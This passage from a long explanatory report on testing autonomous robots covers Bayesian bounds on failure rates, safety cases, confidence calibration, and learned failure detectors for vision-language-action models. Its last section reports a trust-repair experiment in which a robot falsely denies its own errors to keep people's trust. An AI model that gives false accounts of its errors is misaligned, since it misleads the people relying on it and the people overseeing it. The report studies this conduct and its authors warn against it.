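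Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the robot meets its design goal", and the method finds, among all the priors that fit that belief, the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked this out for driverless cars. If θ is the prior confidence that the failure rate is at or below the goal ε, and p is the limit that the company wants to claim, the confidence after n clean tests is at least

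θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

In this worst case, a good robot barely meets the goal and a bad one barely misses the claimed limit. A much worse robot would be less of a worry because it would soon fail a test.

Suppose the delivery robot's goal is 1 failure in 100,000 crossings, and the company wants to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the company starts out 90% confident that the robot meets the goal, the odds are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence in the claim requires odds of 19 to 1. Each crossing without a failure raises the odds by about 0.1%, so the company needs about 755 of them in a row. The table compares this result with those for other priors and for Kalra and Paddock's problem, for which Zhao and colleagues set a goal 100 times safer than human drivers.

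| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean crossings to claim "below 1 in 1,000" | Miles without a death to match human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 755 | 69 million |
| 50% | 2,970 | 273 million |
| 10% | 5,190 | 476 million |
| Zero-failure bound, no prior | 2,995 | 275 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the required testing by three quarters, while weak evidence means more testing than the ordinary calculation requires. The company that started at 90% had most of its confidence before the first test, so readers of its "95%" should ask where the 90% came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of dangerous faults. Such a record is easier to find for a simple emergency brake than for a neural network, whose design nobody can yet prove correct. Because the method starts with only this partial belief, no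 amount of failure-free testing can support a stronger claim than the goal itself.

If one person has died, a claim of about 4 deaths per billion miles requires 1.15 billion miles of driving under the exact Poisson limit, but 3.9 billion under conservative Bayesian inference, even with 90% prior confidence. The Bayesian figure is higher because the prior allows for a car that meets its goal by being almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence against that possibility.

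Incomplete error reports can make these calculations too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad considered a safety monitor that can fail by intervening without need or by missing a real danger. If its log records only "failure", an assessor might treat both kinds as one and believe that doing so doesn't overstate confidence. Combining them made no difference when there were no failures. After a single failure, an assessor who distinguished the two kinds needed up to about a thousand times as much further failure-free operation in one example as an assessor who did not. In another example, no amount could restore 95% confidence for the assessor who distinguished them. If the kinds of failure were not recorded, the remedy is to repeat the calculation for every possible mix and report the lowest confidence.

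### After an update

A new version of a robot has no test record of its own, but discarding everything learnt about the old version seems wasteful. Zhao and colleagues (2020) let the assessor state how sure they are that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor is certain, the new version needs no further miles to show that it matches human drivers. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million.

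The last figure is larger than the 69 million that the old version needed, because the old version had strong direct evidence behind it and the new one has only a comparison that may be wrong. For the delivery robot, the same formula gives about 205 new crossings at 99% and 1,930 at 80%. A company that ships monthly updates and is 80% sure of each may therefore spend much of its time proving again what it had already proved.

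Test evidence can also count for less when the season changes. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered an unchanged car that had driven through the winter and now had to be shown safe in summer, when difficult conditions were less common. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones, and extra winter evidence added less and less.

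Since no company can wait for certainty, Bishop and colleagues recommend releasing vehicles in stages, which they call confidence bootstrapping. A small fleet operates for a limited period. If its record is clean, the company makes a cautious prediction for the next period and adds vehicles accordingly. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports that they consider some such practice inevitable, because early claims of safety have a real chance of being wrong.

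### What a safety case adds

Many of the doubts so far are about how far a test result applies. More of the same tests would not settle them, so the safety case has to address them. It starts with a claim, which must be specific because, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) observes, no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For the delivery robot, the claim might be that version 5.2 fails at fewer than 1 in 1,000 crossings in this town, in any season.

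Several smaller claims support the overall claim, each with its own evidence. The 3,000 crossings support the claimed failure rate on the test roads. A traffic survey has to show that parked vans are as common on those roads as in the town. Engineers analyse what happens if a camera fails, then disconnect one to check. Once the robot is in service, field data show whether these claims remain true, for instance whether parked vans have become more common.

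Salako and Muhammad propose using conservative Bayesian results as numerical claims within a safety case, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also includes them. It adds that every new version needs some road testing, because a favourable trend from earlier versions is not enough.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, is a standard for the safety cases of driverless vehicles and similar products. It lists topics and pitfalls that the case must address and requires an assessment by someone independent of the developers, but it sets no required mileage. This makes it flexible enough for very different machines, but two assessors may disagree about whether the same case is good enough.

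### Warnings before anyone is hurt

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. The delivery company might claim that its software loses track of an approaching car at no more than 1 crossing in 10,000. If the logs show 1 in 1,000, the claim is false, even if every robot made it across the road.

Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, argues that companies should track and report such violations, along with near misses, instead of waiting for crashes. One reason is that violations are more frequent, so they can reveal a problem sooner. Suppose the software loses track of a car at 1 crossing in 1,000, and 1 in 100 of those lapses forces a driver to brake hard. A fleet that makes 2,000 crossings a day would lose track of a car about twice a day but force a driver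 to brake hard only about once every 50 days. By tracking the lapses, the company could discover the half-second rule in its first week.

Near misses are harder to interpret than crashes. If the robot brakes and nothing happens, that doesn't prove braking was necessary, and Salako and Muhammad note that someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The ratio of near misses to crashes can also change. For example, an update might fix most cases in which the robot loses track of a car but leave the few that lead to crashes. A rise in near misses is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a fall is weak evidence that the robot has become safer. A company that looks harder for near misses will also find more of them, so a regulator that punishes high counts would discourage it from looking.

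### Building a case for a foregone conclusion

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has objected that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Someone whose task is to argue that a robot is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but a public inquiry found that the people who prepared the case had largely assumed that the aircraft was already safe.

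One reply is that every decision to release a robot rests on some argument, and critics can at least challenge a written one. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, also requires the written argument to include defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be wrong. For example, a defeater might state that a parked van may hide a car for longer than half a second. The company would have to answer it with evidence or weaken its claim.

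This helps only with doubts that somebody thinks of. The company's own staff may miss the awkward ones, though independent assessors can add some. Indicators from the field protect better against surprises, because a lost car appears in the count whether or not anyone predicted the van. Chance and colleagues similarly want certification to continue while a system operates, especially if the system can change its own behaviour.

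### Different questions, different amounts of evidence

The developer can often manage with the least data. If the robot fails at 1% of crossings, 300 crossings have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure, and one well-logged failure may be enough to find the fault. An afternoon of testing can be enough to decide that the robot is not ready, though deciding that it is ready takes much more.

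A regulator faces the same imbalance with higher stakes. It might require 300,000 clean crossings, or fewer with strong prior evidence, before granting a permit on the claim that the failure rate is "below 1 in 100,000". It may need only three failure reports to withdraw the permit. If the claim were true, a fleet making 2,000 crossings a day would have less than a 1 in 800 chance of three or more failures in its first ten days. The regulator can act this early only if the company reports all three failures promptly. Error reports are therefore most useful to the regulator soon after release, when there are too few clean crossings to prove much.

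How much testing members of the public should want depends on how many crossings they are exposed to. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a customer whose grocery deliveries involve ten crossings a week would see a failure about once every two years, and might reasonably be satisfied with the original 3,000 tests. The town's drivers and pedestrians share the road with all twenty robots and would face two failures a day at the same rate, so they have good reason to ask for the 300,000 tests.

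## Tests of robots that predict their own failures

If a delivery robot completes many test crossings without failing, its overall failure rate is probably low, but those results don't show whether the next gap in the traffic is safe to take. To decide that, the robot needs its estimate, made at the kerb, of the chance that this crossing will fail. One crossing cannot confirm or refute such an estimate, so engineers collect many estimates and compare them with the outcomes.

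### Scoring a stated confidence

Suppose the robot gives each of 200 crossings a 90% chance of success, and 160 succeed. That is an 80% success rate, so the robot is overconfident by 10 points. A reliability diagram plots observed success against stated confidence, so a calibrated robot's results lie on the diagonal. These 200 crossings appear as a dot 10 points below it. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 74% to 85%, which excludes 90%. With 16 successes in 20 crossings, the interval would run from 56% to 94%, and the robot's 90% estimate could have been right.

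Expected calibration error averages such gaps, weighting each group of crossings by its size. If the robot also rated 800 crossings at 99% and 784 of them succeeded (98%), the error would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 points. That looks small, even though the robot's confidence is off by 10 points on the crossings where it has some doubt.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. The score for the 200 crossings is (160 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.9²) / 200 = 0.17. If the robot had said 80% every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.16. Better software might rate 140 of the crossings at 95%, of which 133 succeed, and the other 60 at 45%, of which 27 succeed. It would also be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would be 0.11, and the company could tell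 the robot to refuse the 60 doubtful crossings.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study of software agents rather than robots, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separately measure this ability to tell good attempts from bad ones. They pair every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence. Robotics papers call the result ROC-AUC. Guessing would score 50%, and the better crossing software would score 83% if ties count as half.

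Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, add a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. The logarithmic penalty for a failure is three times as large at 99.9% confidence as at 90%, whereas the Brier penalty rises by only about a quarter. The logarithmic score seems the better choice for a robot that can hurt someone.

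### Confidence built from five factors

Some robots plan with an explicit model, which lists the situations they may meet, the actions available, the probable result of each action and a reward for each outcome. Israelsen and Ahmed, whose survey separated hard assurances from soft ones, worked with colleagues on a way for such robots to assess themselves. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, describe a scale from −1, a complete lack of confidence, to +1, complete confidence. The score draws on five factors:

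- whether the robot has correctly turned the user's wishes into goals
- whether its model and data are close enough to the real world
- whether its planning algorithm, the solver, copes well with this problem
- whether the expected outcomes meet the user's standard
- how the robot has performed in the past

To assess expected outcomes, the delivery company first sets a standard, such as reaching the far kerb within 30 seconds without stopping in the carriageway. The robot then simulates the crossing many times with its own model, compares the spread of results with the standard, and converts the margin into a score.

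A good model is of little use if the robot has no time to find a good plan, so solver quality needs its own score. In the 2018 paper, researchers trained a second model to predict how well a solver will do on a new problem, an idea borrowed from research on how hard problems are for particular algorithms. They tested it on a simulated ground vehicle that leads a convoy out of a road network while a pursuer hunts it. The vehicle gains 1,000 points for escaping, loses 1,000 if the pursuer catches it and loses one for each step it takes. The researchers varied the solver, its settings and the environment, and report that the solver quality score changed in the way they wanted.

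*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) develops the calculations for expected outcomes and solver quality, with a simulated delivery robot as the running example. It discusses the other three factors as future work. The simulations test whether the scores respond sensibly, but they don't show how often a robot with a score of +0.8 succeeds on a real street.

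In the case of the car behind the parked van, a robot that plans from the faulty map will predict a good outcome no matter how good its solver is. Only a check of the model against the world could lower its confidence, and this check is one of the three factors still to be worked out.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can turn any warning score into an alarm and limit how often that alarm is false. Suppose the delivery robot computes a score that tends to rise when a crossing is going wrong, and the company will accept false alarms on up to 10% of successful crossings.

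1. The company collects 99 successful crossings that played no part in designing the score.
2. It notes the highest score reached during each one.
3. It sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the threshold.
4. In service, the robot raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds the threshold.

The guarantee holds if the next successful crossing comes from the same mix as the 99, because its highest score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only in the top ten places, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%.

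Statisticians call the assumption exchangeability, meaning that the order of the crossings carries no information. It fails if the company calibrates in June and operates in November. Even when it holds, the 10% is an average across all crossings. If one crossing in five is at a busy junction, the robot could raise false alarms at half of those and none elsewhere. The company also set the threshold from successes alone, so it does not limit how many failures the robot misses. A random score would meet the 10% limit and miss nine failures in ten.

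KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), was an influential early use in robotics, designed for robots that plan with a large language model. Zollo and Zemel say it lets the planner ask for help with ambiguous instructions while keeping a statistical guarantee on task completion. The planner scores several possible next steps, and calibration sets a cut-off that the right step will pass with a chosen probability. The robot carries out the step if only one passes and asks a person if several do. For example, a delivery robot told to leave the bag "by the door" of a house with two doors would ask which one. A robot that asked every time would also satisfy the guarantee, so a test report should include how often the robot asks for help as well as how often it succeeds.

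### Reading confidence from a learned policy

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", into movements. Many choose each movement from a fixed set, much as a language model chooses its next word, and assign a probability to every option. Before the robot moved, Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the options the model had chosen, then tested whether this average predicted success at the whole task. It might not, because the model is trained to predict the next movement, and the robot can still drop a bowl when every chosen movement had a high probability.

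The tests covered four models (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Compressed versions of OpenVLA were also included, making 22 combinations of model and task suite. Each suite had ten tasks with 50 starting positions each, for a total of 500 trials. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated where they succeeded more often, but UniVLA and NORA did not clearly show this pattern.

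Even with 500 trials, chance can affect how well calibrated a model appears. Zollo and Zemel sorted the trials into 12 groups by confidence, with about 42 in each. If a group's true success rate is 80%, chance alone moves the observed rate by about five points on average. Readers therefore need the paper's bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the trials 2,000 times, to judge whether one model is really better calibrated than another.

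Confidence became more reliable until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or became less reliable. An arm that has just knocked over a wine bottle may report high confidence in its next movement even though it has already failed the task. In one simulated run where the arm knocked over a bottle, confidence had dropped well before contact, so a rule that stopped robots with low confidence near fragile objects might have prevented the accident. In another run, the same rule would have stopped a robot that went on to succeed.

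Two simple corrections reduced OpenVLA's calibration error. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut the error by up to about 40%. Adjusting the confidence separately for each direction of movement and for the gripper cut it by almost 20% in some cases, compared with using a single adjustment for all of them. Neither correction changes the robot's actions, so neither makes it succeed more often.

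### Training a detector to recognise failure

A developer can also train a second, much smaller network to monitor the first for signs of failure. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) ran several vision-language-action models many times and labelled each run as a success or a failure. They recorded the models' internal activity at every step and trained the small network to give failed runs higher scores. They then used conformal prediction on successful runs to set a threshold that varies over the course of a task. When the score exceeds this threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over.

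Simulated tests can make such a detector look better than it is. In LIBERO, a successful run ends as soon as the task is done, while a failed run continues to the time limit, so a detector that only counted seconds would separate the two perfectly. Gu and colleagues removed this clue by judging all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

They also tested the detector on a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, including closing a drawer, stacking blocks and unfolding a cloth. For each task they collected 30 successes and 30 failures. The better of their two designs reached a ROC-AUC of 86.8% on tasks it had trained on but only 64.2% on three held-out tasks. Four simpler measures based on the model's action probabilities scored between 46% and 54% on the held-out tasks, which is no better than guessing.

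This seems to conflict with Zollo and Zemel, who found action probabilities informative. But a model can have a low calibration error just because its average confidence matches its average success rate, even if its confidence is no higher on successful runs than on failed ones. Zollo and Zemel found that this explained part of their pattern but not all of it. The two studies also used different tasks and measured confidence at different moments. A developer who wants the robot to stop before it fails should look first at the ROC-AUC, which measures how well confidence separates successful runs from failed ones.

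The conformal guarantee also failed on held-out tasks. The false alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit on three of the five benchmarks because the new tasks did not come from the same mix as the calibration runs.

The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) requires no examples of failure, which is useful when failures cause damage. It looks for activity inside the robot's model that is unlike the activity seen in training, and for successive plans that contradict each other. *FailureSpot* (2026) scores its detector at each moment as well as over whole runs, because an alarm is of little use after the damage has happened.

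### When conditions change

A robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA in simulation 1,400 times under seven kinds of change: to the background, camera, wording, light, image noise, layout or the robot's starting position. It failed 649 times and succeeded 751 times. Refusing to act in every unfamiliar scene would therefore have prevented more successes than failures.

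Their system first decides whether the scene has changed, then estimates the risk of failure. The first stage recognised 84.6% of the changed scenes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the normal ones. It caught every change of camera but only 61% of changes in layout. After 60 movements, the second stage had a ROC-AUC of 0.85.

The researchers evaluated the second stage on all 1,400 runs, including those the first stage had not flagged. The full system, however, gives no risk estimate for a scene that the first stage classifies as normal. That would have happened in about 216 runs, most often after a change of layout, which could be a problem for a hospital that moves its furniture.

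In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make alarms come earlier. They trained their detector only on the part of each failed run before the mistake, so that it would learn what leads up to a failure rather than what follows one. Their data came from 3,180 runs of 228 simulated and eight real tasks. They counted a failure as detected only if the alarm came no later than the mistake, and averaged the detection rate over all thresholds with up to 40% false alarms.

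On the real robot, the detector scored 47.6% on familiar tasks and 25.8% on new ones. An alarm that went off at random at the start of some runs would score 20%. The best earlier detector scored 25.1% on the new tasks, so no method gave much early warning on them.

The same paper describes a method that limits both false alarms and missed failures. The developer chooses the two limits, and the method returns a threshold only if the calibration runs show with 90% confidence that it meets both. Podolinsky and colleagues tried this on 14 simulated splits of the tasks. At false-alarm limits from 15% to 50%, the method returned no threshold for four to seven of them. Returning no threshold is useful because the developer learns before release that the detector is not good enough.

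Where the method returned a threshold, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of cases, depending on the limit chosen, compared with at most 21% for the older methods. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the older methods have to produce a threshold for every split, including the difficult ones. Only seven to ten splits were left, so the 86% is six out of seven, with a 95% interval from 42% to almost 100%. Podolinsky and colleagues call these results trends, not precise rates.

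### How many alarms are real

What an alarm means depends on how often the robot fails. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the smallest share of alarms that will be followed by a failure. If a proportion π of all runs fail, the detector catches at least β of the failures, and it raises false alarms in at most α of the successful runs, then

P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)α].

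This was between 58% and 71% in their tests. However, laboratory robots fail more often than a robot fit for street use should. The table shows the result for a detector that catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of successful runs.

| Share of runs that fail | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 89% |
| 1 in 10 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |

The detector is equally good in every row. With 2,000 crossings a day and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the delivery fleet's detector would raise about 200 false alarms a day and catch one or two real failures. Experiments on people are needed to find out whether a remote operator would still be paying attention.

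For half the alarms to be real at that failure rate, the company would have to cut false alarms to about 0.08% of successful crossings while still catching 80% of failures. Setting a threshold that strict with conformal prediction requires at least about 1,250 successful calibration crossings.

### Reporting a prototype test

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit and colleagues (2024) complained that robotics papers often gave a success rate with little information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. They asked for statistical analysis and descriptions of how the robots failed.

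Small tests rarely show which of two prototypes is better. Suppose version A of the delivery robot unloads its groceries properly on 8 of 10 doorsteps and version B on 6 of 10. The 95% confidence interval for version A's success rate runs from 44% to 97%. If the two versions were equally good and 14 of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap of at least two successes 63% of the time. The company would need about 80 attempts with each version to reliably distinguish a true success rate of 80% from one of 60%.

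The number of tasks can matter more than the number of runs. In one of Gu and colleagues' simulated benchmarks, each robot had 100 runs on each of four tasks, with one task held out. They repeated the test with three random choices of held-out task. One rival detector averaged 53% on the held-out tasks, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so reporting just one choice could have made it look excellent or useless.

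Engineers comparing two versions should also run the trials in random order. If they test version A in the morning and version B in the afternoon, any difference in results may come from a drained battery or wet steps. Whoever sets up the groceries and judges the result should not know which version is running, since people tend to judge the version they built more generously.

A developer who wants to stop testing early can do so honestly by using a sequential test. Suppose the developer must decide whether a robot's success rate is 80%, which is too low, or 90%, which is good enough. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and each failure halves them. The developer starts at even odds and stops when they reach 19 to 1 either way, which limits the chance of each kind of wrong decision to about 5%. The robot would pass if its first 25 attempts all succeeded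 and be rejected if its first five all failed. Most real tests take longer because the results are mixed.

A report is more useful to the engineers who must fix the robot if it lists the types of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues use ten, including failed grasps, failed placements and lack of progress. They had an AI model, Gemini, label the videos for about one cent per failed run. At that price, developers have no excuse for reporting only a percentage, although someone should check a sample of the labels by hand. Even people can find it difficult to decide when a failure began. Gu and colleagues' annotators had to judge robots that froze and might have recovered, or that kept missing an object until time ran out. A report should therefore state the rule its annotators followed.

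### Industrial readiness

Factories need much more from a robot model than a good success rate. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) drew up 149 criteria for industrial use and applied them to 324 models that can handle objects. The criteria cover the models as well as the tools and support around them. They consider safe operation under uncertainty one of the abilities that truly general industrial robots need.

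Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria, typically doing well in a few areas and not covering the rest. Kube and colleagues conclude that progress depends less on doing well on benchmarks than on building safety, real-time operation, perception and affordable integration into systems that an auditor can check.

The survey needed 48,276 judgments, one for each combination of model and criterion. A language model assisted, and the researchers checked its judgments against those of experts. Since the evidence came from the published literature, a surveyed model may score badly because its makers never reported a feature. This makes little difference to a factory manager, since an undocumented fault report is no help when the line stops.

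### What a regulator can take from a laboratory score

For developers, these tests are worth running before every release. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector trains in about seven seconds and calibrates in a few thousandths of a second, so most of the work is collecting fresh runs. The results show which tasks the robot should refuse, where it is overconfident, and whether an alarm comes early enough to act on. A more capable version still needs the same checks. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models behind software agents and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

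Measures of how well a robot predicts its failures don't give regulators its failure rate. A robot that predicts a 60% chance of success at each crossing and fails at 40% of them is perfectly calibrated, but it should not be on the road. Researchers may also choose the mix of successes and failures in a laboratory test, as Gu and colleagues did when they collected 30 of each. The usual scores also don't account for severity, so a dropped bowl and an injured child each count as one failure.

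Zollo and Zemel warn against taking their results as evidence of safety in the real world. Their simulations left out sensor noise, delays, broken hardware and people behaving unexpectedly. An equivalent study with physical robots would take thousands of runs, which they considered too slow and expensive.

Robots in service already make thousands of runs, and a regulator could require the company to log each result with the stated confidence, which the draft black-box standard leaves out. The regulator could then draw the reliability diagram for wet evenings or for streets with parked vans. High confidence takes the most data to check. By the zero-failure bound, checking a rating of 99.9% takes about 3,000 crossings with that rating and no failures. The delivery fleet makes that many crossings in a day and a half, but they count only if the log also records when a driver had to brake.

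## Experiments on people told of a robot's doubts and errors

An accurate warning is useful only if the person who receives it responds well. To test this, researchers need to measure how often people rely on the robot when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose a remote operator approves 90% of a delivery robot's good crossings and 90% of its bad ones. The company adds a confidence display, and she now approves 60% of each. She relies on the robot less, but she is no better at telling good crossings from bad. If she had instead approved 85% of the good crossings and 30% of the bad, the display would have helped.

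A trust questionnaire can show that a person's trust in a robot has dropped, but not whether that trust is now better calibrated, meaning closer to what the robot can in fact do. This matters for the common claim that admitting faults builds trust. *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (Shill, Hakim and Dey, 2024) reports a four-stage survey in which trust rose when robots acknowledged errors or limitations and fell when failures were frequent or repeated. But if a robot is no more reliable after acknowledging an error, the extra trust may be misplaced.

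### Confidence shown during the task

Some of the earliest experiments came from a joint project of the University of Massachusetts Lowell and Carnegie Mellon University. Participants shared control of a robot with its software and could switch between more and less autonomous modes, while the robot's reliability dropped at certain points. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that the drops affected participants' trust, when and how often they switched modes, and how well they thought they had done. But they tied their trust more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to match trust to reliability.

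In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013), Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues added feedback about the robot's confidence and measured trust during the run. The feedback changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust. This is the reverse of the result Israelsen and Ahmed mentioned, where trust rose but behaviour stayed the same. A company that measures only trust could therefore also miss a useful display.

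Measured trust also depends on when people are asked. When the robot became unreliable early in a run, people's trust fell, but a questionnaire at the end of the run did not show the drop.

Slides by Holly Yanco, one of the project's leaders, give more detail on what appears to be the same experiment (Yanco, in *Designing Robots for Humans*). The 16 participants, whose average age was 22, were split into two groups of eight that received different styles of feedback. Yanco reports that feedback did not affect trust but led to a better strategy for allocating control, along with more work for the operator and more switching between modes. A project report on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, also describes the extra work but says that status feedback improved trust. The experiment had too few participants to settle this disagreement.

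The better allocation of control is the more useful finding because it suggests that people took over at better moments. *Robot confidence and trust alignment* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013) describes ways to measure whether an operator's trust rises and falls with the robot's performance from moment to moment. Such measures come closer to measuring calibration than an average trust score does.

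*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), a more recent experiment on shared control, compared four kinds of feedback (sparse or rich, visual or audio) with a baseline. In a sorting task, sparse visual feedback raised the average trust rating from 4.56 to 5.52, which remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a shelving task, it raised the rating from 4.40 to 5.28, which was not significant. Because the two gains are almost the same size, these results are weak evidence that the feedback works for one task and not the other. Rich feedback produced no significant gain in either task, so the experiment gives no sign that people trust a robot more when they receive more information about it.

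### Whether people catch the mistakes

The most direct test of whether stated doubt helps people tell good actions from bad used an AI model rather than a robot. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle in which a person tells the AI which pieces to place. The person can see the target pattern but not the AI's pieces, so an instruction such as "the pink piece" may fit several of them. The study's 210 participants took the instructor's role. For each placement in a series, they estimated how likely it was to be right and chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction.

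Each participant saw one version of the AI's messages. The table shows how often they accepted right and wrong placements.

| What participants saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Original message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description plus doubt on about half of the wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
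| Description plus doubt whenever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message plus a view of the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

With the original messages, participants could not tell when the AI was right. It often described its piece vaguely or repeated the instruction, and participants rated its apparent confidence at about 86 out of 100, although it was right only 36% of the time on these puzzles.

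Expressions of doubt helped people a great deal when they appeared only with wrong placements, but no deployed system could do this because it would have to know the right answers. In the realistic version, the same words appeared whenever the AI's uncertainty passed a threshold, and that uncertainty predicted its errors only slightly better than chance (a ROC-AUC of about 55%). People then rejected many more correct placements and still accepted half of the wrong ones. They were worse at telling the two apart than people who saw the precise description with no expression of doubt.

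The better of Gu and colleagues' failure detectors reached only 64% on unfamiliar tasks, so a robot that voiced doubt whenever its detector raised an alarm might also make its operator more hesitant without making her much better at judging when to trust it.

The cost of badly aimed doubt grows when failures are rare. Suppose ten in every 1,000 crossings would fail, and a remote operator approved crossings at the rates in the table. Compared with the original messages, precise descriptions would lead her to stop two more bad crossings and four more good ones. Well-aimed doubt would stop four more bad crossings and about 50 more good ones. Doubt based on the AI's own uncertainty would stop three more bad crossings and nearly 190 more good ones. (Most placements in the puzzle were wrong, so an operator who seldom saw a failure would presumably approve far more of everything.)

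A precise description may therefore be a better first step than a confidence number. The operator could not tell from the delivery robot's 95% that there was a car behind the parked van. If her screen had instead shown "lane empty" just after she watched a car pass behind the van, she would have had a reason to stop the robot.

Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier research on AI advice with similar findings. Zhang and colleagues found that people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In a study by Kim and colleagues, phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. Rechkemmer and Yin found that people's acceptance of AI advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence.

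The puzzle study also has limits. Participants judged recordings, so their choices had no effect on the outcome, and each version had only about 42 participants. The researchers treated the comparison with the AI's own uncertainty as exploratory.

### Apologies, denials and promises

After a failure, a robot can play a prewritten sentence, such as an apology. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, tested three such sentences on 400 people recruited online. Each participant worked in a virtual warehouse with a robot that picked ten boxes. The participant checked the serial number on each box against the one on a monitor, approved or rejected the box, and gained or lost a point. The robot picked the wrong box on its third, sixth and ninth picks.

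After each error, some participants heard an apology ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time"), some a promise to do better, and some a denial ("I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong"). A fourth group heard nothing, and a fifth worked with a robot that made no errors. Each group had 80 people. Participants answered a three-item trust questionnaire before and after each error.

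The robot's denial was false, and its statements did not affect what it did next. After promising to get the right box next time, it got two boxes right and then made another scheduled error.

Before the task, participants also rated how capable they thought the robot was of having feelings. The higher their rating, the better their trust held up after an apology. Each extra point on the scale improved the change in trust by 0.44 after an apology, compared with 0.15 when the robot stayed silent. The difference of 0.29 has a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.54, so the effect could be substantial or very small. There was no such pattern after promises. Participants' ratings of the robot's ability to plan and act on intentions made no difference.

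Esterwood and Robert conclude that denials, like apologies, work better on people who attribute feelings to the robot. The evidence is weaker for denials, because their figure (0.32) did not differ significantly from the figure for silence. Still, it would be worrying if a false account of an error worked even nearly as well as an admission.

Earlier experiments on these strategies had mixed results, and some researchers had suggested that attempts to repair trust stop working after repeated errors. In the warehouse, apologies and denials remained effective through all three errors among people who attributed a lot of feeling to the robot. Other studies have found that a robot with a friendly manner seems more capable of feeling, so giving a robot such a manner could be an easy way to keep customers after a failure. Esterwood and Robert warn that designing robots for this purpose may be deceptive,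 and that an effective apology from a robot that can't do the job will lead people to trust it when they should not.

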